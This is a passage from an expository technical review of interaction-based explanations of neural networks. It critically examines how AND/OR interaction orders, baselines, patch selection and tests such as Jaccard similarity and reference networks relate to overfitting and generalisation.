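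When Chen and colleagues extract interactions from several networks together, the main penalty counts only the strongest effect among the networks for each set of input parts. Once one network has a strong effect, the others can have it too with little added penalty. For one input sentence, they list the 50 strongest interactions of two BERT models, which shared 25 interactions under this method and 16 under separate extraction. The method also includes a penalty on all the effects, with an adjustable weight from 0 to 1, and agreement fell as this weight increased. Some of the reported agreement therefore comes from the procedure itself.

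Recurrence in a second network is still a good check against noise, because independent irregularities agree only by chance. But genuine high-order effects pass this check less often. Suppose that two networks both have a genuine effect of 0.2, with s = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1 as before. An effect that is salient in the first network is also salient with the same sign in the second almost always at order 2, in 89% of cases at order 6, and in only 53% at order 10. Effects that consist only of irregularity also recur, in about 11% of cases at order 6 and 38% at order 10.

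Irregularity of this size could not by itself lower the recurrence rate of genuine sixth-order effects to about 33%, the share of sixth-order strength that recurred in the group's 2026 study of image classifiers. The rate would be about that low if seven in ten of the listed effects were pure irregularity. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the noise in real networks, but they show why a falling recurrence rate should be compared with the rate that noise alone would produce at the same order.

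### Grey squares and ten chosen patches

Every interaction also depends on the baseline value that stands for a missing patch. In the cat example, suppose a different baseline colour raised the output on the fully masked picture from −2 to 0 and left the other three outputs unchanged. The ear's effect would change from 1 to −1, the eye's from 2 to 0 and the pair's from 2 to 4. The cancellation ratio would rise from 0 to 0.4 and most of the strength would be at order 2, even though the network and the picture are the same.

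A baseline can also hide a patch's effect completely. Masking a patch that already has the baseline colour changes nothing, so every AND interaction that includes it is exactly zero. If a classifier recognised leopards by a black edge, a black baseline would show no effect for that edge, but a mid-grey one could.

For images, Cheng and colleagues use the dataset average as the baseline value. They acknowledge that such choices can introduce bias and point to a method that learns better baselines. According to Ren and colleagues, that method uses the sparsity of the interactions to define the best baseline, so it also favours explanations with few effects.

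Masked pictures are also unlike most pictures a network was trained on, so its output for a cat with seven grey squares across its face may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary cats. This problem affects low orders as well as high ones. An AND effect of a single patch compares the fully masked picture with one that shows only that patch, so the simplest AND effects depend on the most heavily masked pictures. An AND effect among all ten patches uses the whole range, from fully masked to intact. The simplest OR effects, by contrast, depend on pictures that are nearly complete.

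Keeping the rest of the picture visible makes the masked versions more natural, but the effects then cover only the selected patches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tested 15-token sentences with every token included, and a small number of interactions still matched the outputs well. They did not repeat this test on pictures, where extraction took about 27 seconds per handwritten digit even with only a few patches selected.

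The order of an effect depends on how the researcher divides the image into patches and which patches they select. If the network needs a whole ear and the ear fits in one patch, the effect has order 1. On a grid twice as fine in each direction, the ear covers four patches and the same dependence has order 4, which Li and colleagues would call high. Leaving patches out lowers the measured order. A rule that needs 20 patches shows up as an effect of order 5 if the researcher selected only five of them and the other 15 stay visible.

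The choice of patches matters most when the question is whether a network relies on something outside the object. For CIFAR-10 pictures, Cheng and colleagues divided the image into 8 × 8 patches of 4 × 4 pixels and drew 12 at random from the central 6 × 6. They reasoned that the network mainly uses the foreground, but a check for shortcuts has to test that assumption. Their choice excludes the outer ring of 28 patches, or 44% of the picture. A dark border two pixels wide or a 4 × 4 pixel marker in a corner would lie entirely within that ring and remain visible in every masked version, so no extracted interaction could include it.

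### Other ways of dividing the output

The AND and OR effects are one way to rewrite the 2^n outputs, and the Fourier transform, also called the Walsh or Hadamard transform in this setting, is another. It assigns each patch the value +1 if it is visible and −1 if it is masked. The coefficient of a set is the average, over all masked versions, of the output multiplied by the values of the patches in the set. The output for any masked version is exactly the sum of all the coefficients, each multiplied by the values of its set's patches in that version.

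Averaging reduces noise that an alternating sum would amplify. With ten patches, independent irregularities of standard deviation s change each Fourier coefficient by about s/32, whatever its order, but change the AND effect of order 10 by about 32s. *SPEX* (2025), a paper on explaining language models from outside the Shanghai group, makes this contrast. It warns that the AND transform, known in mathematics as the Möbius transform, can amplify small noisy variations, which limits its practical use. The criticism is brief and concerns noise in general, not overfitting.

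The Fourier transform cannot recover information lost to noise. A real AND effect of size c among ten patches spreads evenly over all the Fourier coefficients, at c/1,024 each. The noise in each coefficient is s/32, so the signal-to-noise ratio is c/(32s), the same as for the AND effect itself. The advantage of the transform is that noise no longer appears as large effects that seem to need explaining.

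Other measures limit the order in advance. The Shapley–Taylor index with a limit of 2 keeps the AND effects of single patches and divides every higher-order effect among the pairs it contains, using a formula that Li and Zhang prove. Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues proposed in 2022, finds the single-patch and pair effects that best fit the outputs on all masked versions, weighting some versions more than others. The methods give the following results for the majority vote of three patches.

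| Method | Each patch | Each pair | All three | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| OR effects | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Fourier coefficients | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 0.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, limit 2 | 0 | 1/3 | none | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, limit 2 | 1/3 | 0 | none | 0 |

The vote is the same in every row, but depending on the method, its strength lies mostly in single patches or mostly in pairs, and the cancellation ranges from considerable to none. Because these indices are limited to order 2, they cannot be used to test a claim about high-order effects.

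*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* avoids the growth of noise in another way. It measures the interaction between two patches by comparing four outputs in a given context, then averages over contexts of the same size. The irregular part is therefore at most 2s, however many other patches are visible. If networks show strong interactions between pairs in large contexts, the alternating sum over large sets is not the cause.

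A finding about overfitting would be more convincing if it held for AND and OR effects, for Fourier coefficients and under more than one baseline colour. Recent algorithms make some of these checks practical for larger inputs. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method of its kind to handle about 1,000 input features, far more than the 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 picture on an 8 × 8 grid. SPEX saves time by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. That assumption suits the parity of many patches, which has a single coefficient, but would fail for the sky rule, which is spread equally over 1,023.

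## Why theory expects complex interactions to generalise worse

Calculating interactions from a network's outputs amplifies irregularities in those outputs, and the amplification grows with the order of the interaction. Quanshi Zhang's group has used this effect to build a theory of learning in which noise during training keeps a network from learning interactions among many parts until late. The theory could explain when a network learns an interaction, but not whether that interaction will generalise to new pictures. The arguments that complex interactions generalise worse come mostly from counting the possible interactions and from studying which functions neural networks tend to learn.

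### Learning under shrinking noise

The central theorem is in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, which Ren and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It concerns a single input with n parts, and the argument has three steps:

1. Exact matching allows them to write the network's output as a sum over interactions. Each interaction has a weight, which is its effect, and a trigger, which is 1 when all its parts are visible and 0 otherwise.
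2. They treat learning as a regression. The targets are the fully trained network's outputs on all 2^n masked versions, and the task is to find weights that reproduce them.
3. To represent an earlier moment in training, they add random noise to every trigger, with mean zero and variance 2^k σ² for an interaction of order k. The weights at that moment are the ones that minimise the expected squared error.

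Write y(S) for the trained network's output with the parts in S visible, and w(T) for the weight of the set T. The expected error is then

average over all S of (y(S) − Σ w(T))² + σ² Σ 2^|T| w(T)²,

where the first sum runs over the subsets T of S and the second over all sets. The first term measures the mismatch with the trained network. The second comes from the noise, which does more damage when the weight multiplying it is larger. It acts as a penalty on large weights, and the penalty doubles with each additional part. Ren and colleagues assume that σ² falls as training proceeds. At σ² = 0 the penalty is gone and the weights equal the trained network's own interactions.

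Two patches, A and B, are enough to see what the penalty does. Suppose the trained network has a single interaction of size 1, belonging either to A or to the pair. Solving the regression gives these weights:

| Interaction in the trained network | σ² | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| A alone | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
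| the pair | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| the pair | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

At the higher noise level, the regression recovers 55% of the single-patch effect but only 23% of the pair effect. It replaces part of the missing pair effect with separate effects of A and B, which the trained network does not have. Low-order interactions can therefore appear first even when the finished rule contains none. In that case, they only roughly approximate the rule.

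A simplified case shows the trend for larger sets. If the trained network has a single interaction, of order k, and the regression may use only that interaction, it recovers a share 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of it. With σ² = 0.01, that share is 96% at order 1, 61% at order 3 and 9% at order 5. With σ² = 0.0001, it is 91% at order 5 but only 13% at order 8. When σ² falls a hundredfold, the regression recovers the same share at an order roughly three higher.

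The noise accounts for only a factor of 2 in the factor of 4. The other factor of 2 arises because a set of k parts is fully visible in one of every 2^k masked versions, so leaving out its effect adds less error when k is large. Ordinary training mostly uses intact pictures, where every set is fully visible, so it is not obvious what would produce the second factor there.

### What the theorem assumes and what it predicts

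The regression needs a fixed target, which Ren and colleagues justify with earlier findings that different networks trained for the same task encode similar interactions. That seems only roughly true, because the interactions extracted separately from the two BERT models that Chen and colleagues compared overlapped little. To justify the shrinking noise, Ren and colleagues argue that a network's parameters start out random and become meaningful during training. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which they take to mean that training suppresses most of the noisy parameters and leaves a few useful ones.

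The form of the noise is harder to defend. Their lemma starts from independent noise on the outputs, which gives an order-k interaction an error with variance 2^k σ², whatever the interaction's size. They divide this error by the interaction's weight to turn it into noise on the trigger, then simplify by giving all triggers of the same order the same variance. The penalty depends on this simplification. If they instead kept dividing by the weight as the regression adjusted it, the noise would add the same amount to the error at every weight, so no level of noise would shrink the weights.

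They also assume that the noise on different triggers is independent, but interactions that share parts are computed from some of the same outputs. Under the lemma's own assumptions, the errors of a pair and of a set of three that contains it have a correlation of −0.71.

The result in the paper's title is also less fully proved than its abstract suggests. Ren and colleagues prove the formula for the weights, and they prove that sets of the same order respond equally strongly to the target interactions. They also state as a proposition that lower orders always respond more strongly and that this advantage shrinks as the noise falls, but they check it only numerically, for several values of n. The proposition holds for two patches, where the ratio of the responses falls from 2.2 at σ² = 0.1 to 1.4 at σ² = 0.01 and reaches 1 without noise.

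To compare the theory with real training, Ren and colleagues take the target interactions from the finished network and choose the σ² that fits best at each stage. The match at the end of training is therefore guaranteed. They predict how the strength is spread over the orders at each earlier stage, given the fitted σ², and that σ² falls over time. The predicted spreads resemble the observed ones. But they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how σ² relates to the progress of training, so the theory cannot predict the epoch (pass through the training data) in which high-order interactions will appear.

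The theory also covers the start of training only loosely. A randomly initialised network has mostly middle-order interactions, which disappear early in training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the network moving towards the regression's solution under large noise, but their theorem describes only that solution, not how training reaches it.

### Why late does not mean wrong

The regression uses no test data. A high-order interaction that would help on new pictures enters as late as one that fits an accident of the training sample, because the penalty depends only on order. Ren and colleagues note that the finished network's interactions probably include overfitted ones, but the calculation cannot separate these from the rest. They nonetheless suggest treating the moment when high-order interactions increase on a training picture as a sign that the network is overfitting that picture,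 which the theorem alone does not support.

The support has to come from two other results by the group. They observed that high-order interactions recur less often on test data, and they proved that these interactions fluctuate more when noise disturbs the input or the network's parameters. The second result at least suggests a mechanism, since a new picture of a leopard differs from the training pictures in many small ways, and an effect that reverses under small disturbances is unlikely to hold for the new picture.

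OR interactions fit this account badly. Ren and colleagues extend their theory to OR interactions by swapping the roles of visible and masked parts, so an OR effect among ten patches should appear as late as an AND effect among ten. But the rule for recognising the sky is an OR effect of this kind, and it is one of the most robust rules a network can learn.

### A falling curve and one that peaks in the middle

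Cheng and colleagues connect order to generalisation more directly. In their February 2025 paper, they propose that a network's interactions are a mixture of two populations. The strength of the generalisable interactions falls with order, while the strength of the non-generalisable ones is greatest at middle orders. For the positive effects of order m, they model the two as

falling strength = γ × the sum of all positive ŵ(T) with |T| = m,

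middle-peaked strength = β × C(αn, m).

Here ŵ(T) are the weights from the noise regression of Ren and colleagues at some noise level δ, counting AND and OR effects together. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts out of n. The numbers β and γ set the overall size of the two curves. Cheng and colleagues add α because not all parts of the input interact in a trained network, and they use a standard extension of C to non-integers. The strength of the negative effects has the same form.

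The falling curve therefore shows the finished network's interactions after the regression has weakened the high orders, and is not an independent law. The middle-peaked curve starts from a network with random parameters, where each effect behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution. If these draws have the same typical size at every order, the total strength at order m is proportional to the number of sets with m parts.

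The assumption of equal size is questionable, because independent noise on the outputs produces effects whose typical size grows as 2^(m/2). The table compares the two cases for ten parts, with α = 1.

| Order m | Number of sets, and total strength if all effects have size 1 | Total strength if effects have size 2^(m/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 339 |
| 4 | 210 | 840 |
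| 5 | 252 | 1,426 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,680 |
| 7 | 120 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 720 |
| 9 | 10 | 226 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |

Equal-sized effects peak at order 5, and growing effects peak at order 6. A good fit to the formula would not show whether the effects are equal or growing, because setting α to 1.2 also moves the peak to order 6.

In both cases, the strength of the non-generalisable interactions peaks at middle orders. With equal-sized effects, orders 4 to 6 hold 66% of the total strength, while orders 9 and 10 together hold about 1% because they contain few sets of features. That small share does not imply that an individual interaction of order 9 is more likely to generalise than one of order 5.

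The risk at each order depends on the mix of generalisable and non-generalisable interactions. Suppose the falling curve starts at a strength of 100 and halves with each order, and the curve for equal-sized effects peaks at a strength of 20. The non-generalisable share of the strength is then about 1% at order 1, 28% at order 3, 76% at order 5 and 86% at order 7, but only 29% at order 10. If the falling curve were steeper, the share could keep rising through order 10. Cheng and colleagues found that the overlap between interactions from training and test pictures kept decreasing as the order rose. This fits a steeper curve, or effects that grow with order, better than it fits this example.

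Cheng and colleagues assume that non-generalisable interactions behave like noise that is as often positive as negative. Their model uses the same middle-peaked curve for positive and negative effects, so the two cancel at every order. They do not derive this cancellation from overfitting.

To separate the two populations in a real network, Cheng and colleagues adjust α, β, γ and δ until the sum of the curves best fits the measured strengths (20 numbers for ten parts). This sorts the strength by the shape of the distribution, without checking whether any interaction recurs on test data. If a network needed many middle-order interactions, half positive and half negative, the fit would tend to count them as non-generalisable. They acknowledge that their result describes only a general trend, so they cannot guarantee that every interaction in the falling distribution generalises, or that every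 one in the middle-peaked distribution fails to.

### Too many candidates

One statistical reason to distrust high-order interactions is that there can be far more of them, so more will look useful by chance. With 25 input features, there are 300 pairs but 1,081,575 sets of eight. Suppose that ten sets of each size really matter, and that each of the others has a one in 1,000 chance of looking useful in the training sample. A learner that picks up everything that looks useful would find all ten real sets of each size, along with an average of 0.3 false pairs and about 1,080 false sets of eight. More than 97% of the pairs it relies on would hold up on new data, compared with about 1% of the sets of eight.

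Lengerich, Xing and Caruana make this argument in general terms in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020). They add that estimates of high-order effects vary more between samples and that real effects probably shrink as the order rises. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, Petuum and Microsoft Research, so their argument is independent of the Shanghai group's.

Lengerich and colleagues mainly study dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values of a network to zero. If each value is set to zero with probability p, an interaction of k parts survives only if all k values remain, which has probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, an interaction of two parts survives 25% of the time and one of eight parts about 0.4% of the time, so the network gets far fewer chances to learn from the eight-part interaction. They describe this as a learning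 rate that falls exponentially with interaction order.

They say that this decline effectively cancels the growth in the number of possible interactions, but the cancellation is only approximate. With ten parts and p = 0.5, the number of sets peaks at order 5. Multiplying the number of sets at each order by their chance of surviving dropout moves the peak to order 3 but does not remove it.

The factor (1 − p)^k is exact for effects that vanish whenever one of their parts is zero. AND effects have this property if dropout replaces a part with the same baseline value used for masking. An OR effect survives if at least one part remains, which has probability 1 − p^k. At p = 0.5, this probability is 75% for two parts and 99.6% for eight, so larger OR interactions survive dropout better than smaller ones. The argument therefore supports a warning about high-order AND effects, but not about high-order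 interactions in general.

Two further differences limit how directly the result applies to image patches. Lengerich and colleagues define an interaction over a whole dataset, as the variation in the output that a group of inputs explains but no smaller group can, whereas the Shanghai group defines interactions for a single picture. Also, when dropout is applied to a network's internal units, k counts those units rather than parts of the picture.

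They trained networks on 1,500 samples of 25 random features with a random target, so everything the networks learned was spurious. More dropout weakened the learned effects overall, and low-order effects made up a larger share of what remained. Strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters, had a similar but modest influence, and training became unstable before weight decay could match dropout.

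Suppressing interactions also harms performance when some of them are real. Lengerich and colleagues added an artificial class to a collection of newsgroup messages. A network could recognise this class only by checking that k new features were all above 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. On New York bicycle hire data, where the hour, day and week jointly affect demand, the best rate was zero.

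### A preference for simple functions

Large neural networks can represent an enormous number of functions that fit the training data perfectly. Most of these functions would fail on new data, yet trained networks often generalise well. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is because networks are strongly biased towards simple functions even before training. A later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

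They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. The researchers drew random parameters for a network 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by the compressed length of its list of 128 answers.

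The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But the probability that a random network computes a particular function falls roughly as 2^(−K). These trends offset each other, so the networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. As with dropout, an exponential bias towards simplicity counteracts the exponentially larger number of complex possibilities, but here the bias comes from the network itself rather than an added technique.

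To test whether this preference explains good generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in one type of network by drawing the initial parameters from a much wider range, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained the standard and altered versions on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the altered version did considerably worse and usually learned functions more complex than the target. It still strongly favoured simple functions, with the simplest about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. A learner with no preference, choosing at random among the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

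The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did poorly. A bias towards simple functions leads the network to a simple answer even when the right one is complex. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than any other, so the bias helps only because the problems people care about tend to have simple structure. Labelled photographs of animals probably have such structure, but this depends on the data and cannot be derived from the theory.

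A function that is simple in this sense can also have high-order interactions. A rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of seven inputs are on, and 0 otherwise, can be stated in one sentence, yet it has AND effects at every order, which alternate in sign and reach a size of 64 at order 7. The theory of Mingard and colleagues therefore gives reason to distrust high-order interactions only where they occur together with complex functions. Their complexity measure also describes a function over all its inputs, while an interaction describes how the output changes as parts of one image are removed.

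A preference for simple functions may even increase the risk that a network learns shortcuts. The dark edge of the leopard photographs is a simpler cue than the animal's body and legs, so the preference that protects a network from fitting noise also makes it more likely to learn the edge.

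## What is observed as networks train

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) first observed the pattern that the theory of shrinking noise is meant to explain. For *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, they trained seven networks on six datasets for 512 epochs each and extracted AND and OR interactions during training. The image classifiers were older convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet and several versions of VGG) trained on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, photographs of birds, and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The other networks classified sentences by sentiment or classified three-dimensional shapes.

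For the photographs, the researchers laid an 8 × 8 grid over the output of an early layer and drew ten patches at random from the central 36. For the digits, they drew ten from the central 25 of a 7 × 7 grid. They also cropped the bird pictures around the bird. As in the group's layerwise study, the measurements therefore capture little of how a network uses borders and backgrounds.

### Orders fall, then rise

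Before training, the networks had mostly middle-order interactions. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions faded while low-order ones grew, until almost only low-order interactions remained. In the second phase, the order of the interactions gradually rose again and the gap between training and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues saw this sequence in every network. They place the start of overfitting shortly after the second phase begins.

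The timing matches partly by definition, because the boundary between the two phases is defined as the epoch at which the loss gap began to widen. Independently of that definition, most networks lost their high-order interactions just before that epoch and gained new ones after it. The result could have been different if, for example, high-order interactions had been increasing long before the gap opened. But many things increase late in an ordinary training run, including the network's confidence and often the size of its weights, and any of them would match the timing of the gap about as well. A more demanding test would change when the gap opens, perhaps by training on more images, and check whether the timing of the rise in order changes with it.

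Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on the same six datasets for their paper on the theory. They counted an effect as salient if it reached 3% of the average difference between the outputs on the intact and the fully masked input. They also rescaled the strengths at each epoch, leaving only their distribution over the orders. Growth in a network's outputs during training therefore cannot by itself explain a change in this distribution, though more irregular outputs could still shift it towards higher orders.

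Because of the rescaling, a rise in the high-order share also can't show whether a network has come to depend less on simple patterns or has added complex ones on top of them. Suppose the low-order effects have a total size of 8 and the high-order ones a total of 2, and later in training these totals are 12 and 8. The high-order share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although the low-order effects have grown by half.

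Zhang and colleagues write that in the second phase the networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time, and that test accuracy keeps increasing. They still propose to identify when overfitting starts for each training picture. They would distrust a network's answer on a picture, however confident, if the network uses many high-order interactions or if its positive and negative effects nearly cancel out. The loss gap cannot confirm this for a single picture, because it is the difference between averages over two sets of pictures. One could instead retrain the network without the picture and check whether it still classifies the picture correctly.

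### Pictures with wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also created training examples that a network could only fit as exceptions. They took the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training pictures on which a trained network was least confident, changed each label to the network's second choice, and trained networks on the altered data. These networks used interactions of much higher order on 100 relabelled pictures than on 100 ordinary ones.

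This is fairly direct evidence that fitting an accident of the training sample tends to involve many patches at once. A network that has learned what a 7 looks like can call one particular 7 a 1 only if something else outweighs the ordinary evidence that it is a 7.

The comparison is confounded, though, because the relabelled pictures were already the hardest in the collection. Some of the high-order effects may come from the pictures rather than the false labels. A comparison with equally hard, correctly labelled pictures would separate the two. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues give the share of wrong labels as 0.17%, or about 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, but their appendix describes relabelling 100 pictures in each of the ten categories, or 1,000 in total.

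Even if every mislabelled picture showed high-order effects, we could not infer from such effects that a picture is mislabelled. Suppose 0.17% of the pictures are mislabelled and 1% of the correctly labelled ones also show high-order effects. Then only about 15% of the pictures with high-order effects would be mislabelled.

### A phase in which test loss still falls

In a May 2025 technical report, Zhang and colleagues divide the later part of training in two, for three phases in all. They plotted the phases for three image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet and two BERT models on text. The first phase is the same as before. In the second, the networks add both low- and higher-order interactions, and test loss keeps falling, though more slowly than training loss. In the third, nearly all new interactions are high-order, and training loss continues to fall while test loss levels off or rises.

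The invented losses below follow that course.

| Point in training | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the second phase | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| End of the second phase | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| End of the third phase | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both the interaction orders and the gap rise from the first row to the last. Overfitting begins with the second phase if it is defined by the gap, as in the two-phase study, but with the third if it is defined by rising test loss. Stopping training when the order first rises would give a network with a test loss of 1.05, while training longer would give one with a test loss of 0.70.

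In the second phase of training, networks acquire interactions of increasingly high order while their predictions on new pictures improve. This weakens the view that any high-order interaction marks overfitting. The new interactions may generalise worse on average than the earlier ones and still improve the output overall, provided the useful ones help more than the others harm. An excess of high-order interactions beyond some point could mark overfitting, as could the particular interactions that fail to recur. The distribution over orders is not enough to establish either.

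Zhang and colleagues suggest using the generalisation power of interactions to decide when to stop training. Measuring it their way requires training a second network on held-out pictures. Anyone who has such pictures can compute the test loss on them with far less computation, and stop training when it starts to rise. The interactions would be worth the effort if they showed something the test loss does not, such as which pictures or combinations of patches are responsible for the rise.

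The first version of the technical report was visibly a draft. It has placeholders for appendix numbers, and Zhang and colleagues write in its conclusion that they tested no models with more than a billion parameters, although their experiments include language models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They also acknowledge that they have no proof of why the three phases occur, and that only experiments support their claim that high-order interactions generalise less well.

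### The Jaccard test

All of this assumes that high-order interactions generalise worse, which the training curves do not establish. The earlier support for this assumption comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*. They reasoned that an interaction generalises if a network uses it as often, and in the same direction, on test pictures as on training pictures. They averaged the AND effect of each set of patches over all the training pictures of a class and, separately, over all the test pictures of that class. They then compared the two lists of averages, one order at a time, using Jaccard similarity.

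The similarity measure separates positive averages from negative ones, so that a positive effect never matches a negative one. It compares the two sizes for every set of patches and each sign, adds up the smaller values, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The result is 1 if the lists agree completely and 0 if they have nothing in common.

An example with three pairs of patches shows how this works.

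| Pair | Average on training pictures | Average on test pictures | Smaller values | Larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A and C | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the similarity is about 0.64. The last pair changes sign, so it adds nothing to the first sum, and the absolute values of both its numbers go into the second.

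Zhou and colleagues applied the test to networks trained on census records, television news data and MNIST digits, and found that low-order effects were usually more similar between training and test data than high-order ones. In the two-phase study, Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to a LeNet trained on MNIST and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and Tiny-ImageNet. The similarity, averaged over the first ten classes of each dataset, kept falling as the order rose.

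The similarity can fall with order even without overfitting. Suppose a network treats training and test pictures identically, and the true average effect of every set has size 0.1 on both. The researcher still computes each average from a limited number of pictures, so it contains a random error. In the table, the standard deviation of this error is 0.02 at order 2 and doubles with every two further orders, as it does when irregularities in the output are independent. The similarities are approximate and assume normally distributed errors.

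| Order | Standard deviation of the error | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Averages that contain nothing except error would have a similarity of about 0.17, so the curve would level off there and not at zero.

The similarity can also fall when the error stays the same. Zhou and colleagues compared every set of a given order and found that 80% to 95% of all effects were close to zero. If only one set in ten has a true effect of 0.1 and the rest have none, an error of 0.02 gives a similarity of 0.37 instead of 0.80, because the sets with no effect add their errors to the sum of the larger values. Ten patches form 252 possible sets of order 5 but only ten of order 1, so an order with many sets can easily have a larger share with no effect.

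Photographs pose a further problem because the test identifies a set of patches by their positions. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the picture, so a given patch shows roughly the same part of a 7 each time, but a bird's eye can be almost anywhere. If each part of the bird falls in its usual patch in half of the pictures, independently of the others, two parts are both in place in 25% of them and six parts in 1.6%. The average effect at the usual position shrinks accordingly, but the random error does not. A network that recognised every bird correctly by six of its parts could therefore do badly on this test.

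Without training another network, researchers could measure how much of the decline comes from such causes by dividing the training pictures at random into two groups and computing the similarity between the groups' averages. Since the network was trained on both groups, overfitting cannot make them differ. If the similarity at order 6 is 0.41 both between the groups and between training and test pictures, the comparison gives no evidence of overfitting at that order. If it is only 0.25 between training and test pictures, the difference needs an explanation. Each group should have as many pictures as the test sample, since smaller samples have larger errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison in the two-phase study.

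Zhou and colleagues also supported their conclusion by comparing networks of the same design with different degrees of overfitting. The overfitted ones usually had stronger high-order interactions and learned low-order ones more slowly. When the researchers slightly altered inputs to mislead the network, high-order effects were more likely than low-order ones to become inconsistent. The comparison between networks avoids the problem of a different error at each order, because it compares one network's high-order effects with another's. But an overfitted network may have a more irregular output, which would also inflate its high-order effects.

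An object that produces higher-order interactions is not necessarily harder for people to recognise. A small ball covers few pixels and a large ball covers many, so the large ball corresponds to a higher-order interaction, although people recognise both equally easily. The same holds for one object photographed from near and far. In a dataset where some classes fill the frame and others do not, part of the difference in order between pictures may reflect only object size.

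### The reference-network test

In the technical report, Zhang and colleagues judged that the earlier evidence was not rigorous enough. Comparing two distributions shows how well interactions of a given order generalise as a whole, but not which ones do. Under the earlier definition, one could in principle check each interaction by searching for it in many test samples, but this would take too much computation.

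A replacement for the Jaccard test checks whether an interaction recurs, above the threshold and with the same sign, when a reference network trained on the test data processes the same picture. The average generalisation power of a picture's interactions is the share of their total strength that comes from interactions passing this check. Because both networks process the same picture, the check avoids one weakness of the Jaccard test, which needs features such as a bird's eye to be in the same place in different pictures.

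Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare interactions of different orders in nine networks, including VGG classifiers, ResNet classifiers (a deeper convolutional design) and several language models. In most cases, higher-order interactions passed less often. They also note that a useful interaction can fail the test because the reference network, which learns only from test data, may not learn every useful interaction in that data. They therefore trained several reference networks and counted an interaction as generalisable if it appeared in any of them. It remains unclear whether an interaction found in one of many networks really generalises, and they say there is no clear boundary.

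Adding reference networks can only raise the pass rate, and it does so for noise too. In the earlier example of irregular outputs, about 11% of the purely irregular effects recurred in a second network at order 6 and 38% at order 10. With five reference networks, more than 40% would pass at order 6 and about 90% at order 10. The measured generalisation power of high orders therefore depends heavily on how many reference networks the researcher trains.

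The size of the test set also matters. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, and a reference network trained on few pictures may never learn the more complex patterns that a larger sample would support. Networks seem to learn low-order interactions first, so a weak reference network would mostly confirm those. It would fail to confirm high-order interactions because it had too little data, even if they held for every new picture.

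### What a control would have to separate

An interaction may fail to recur in a reference network because it reflects chance features of the first network's training images, which is overfitting. It can also fail to recur for reasons unrelated to those images, such as different random starting parameters, irregular outputs, or an extraction that stopped at a different solution.

Comparing two networks trained on separate halves of the training data does not by itself distinguish between these reasons. Each network can fit chance patterns in its own half, just as the original network can fit chance patterns in the training set and the reference network can fit those in the test set. If the training and test pictures come from the same source, the two comparisons should give about the same result for samples of equal size.

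Interpreting the check requires a second pair of networks, both trained on the same half of the data but from different random starting points. Accidents of the sample affect both networks in this pair, so a failure to recur must have another cause. Suppose 30% of the sixth-order strength recurs between networks trained on different halves. If 35% recurs between networks trained on the same half, nearly all of the failures would have happened even with identical training pictures. If 90% recurs, most of the failures come from the choice of training pictures.

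Neither the two-phase study nor the first version of the technical report includes a comparison of this kind. The small overlap between two extractions from the same BERT model suggests that recurrence could be low even between networks trained on the same data. In 2026 the group reported a pass rate of about a third for image classifiers at order 6, which is hard to interpret without a baseline for such classifiers.

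The technical report also computes the losses after deleting the interactions that fail the test, but this calculation relies on the same classification of interactions, so errors in the classification affect it too.

### Pictures on which a network is confused

Pictures also differ widely in ways that the averages over orders do not show. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied confusing samples, using ten patches per picture, and found that a network represents most pictures mainly through low-order interactions. It represents the confusing samples, which are a minority, through high-order interactions that largely cancel each other out.

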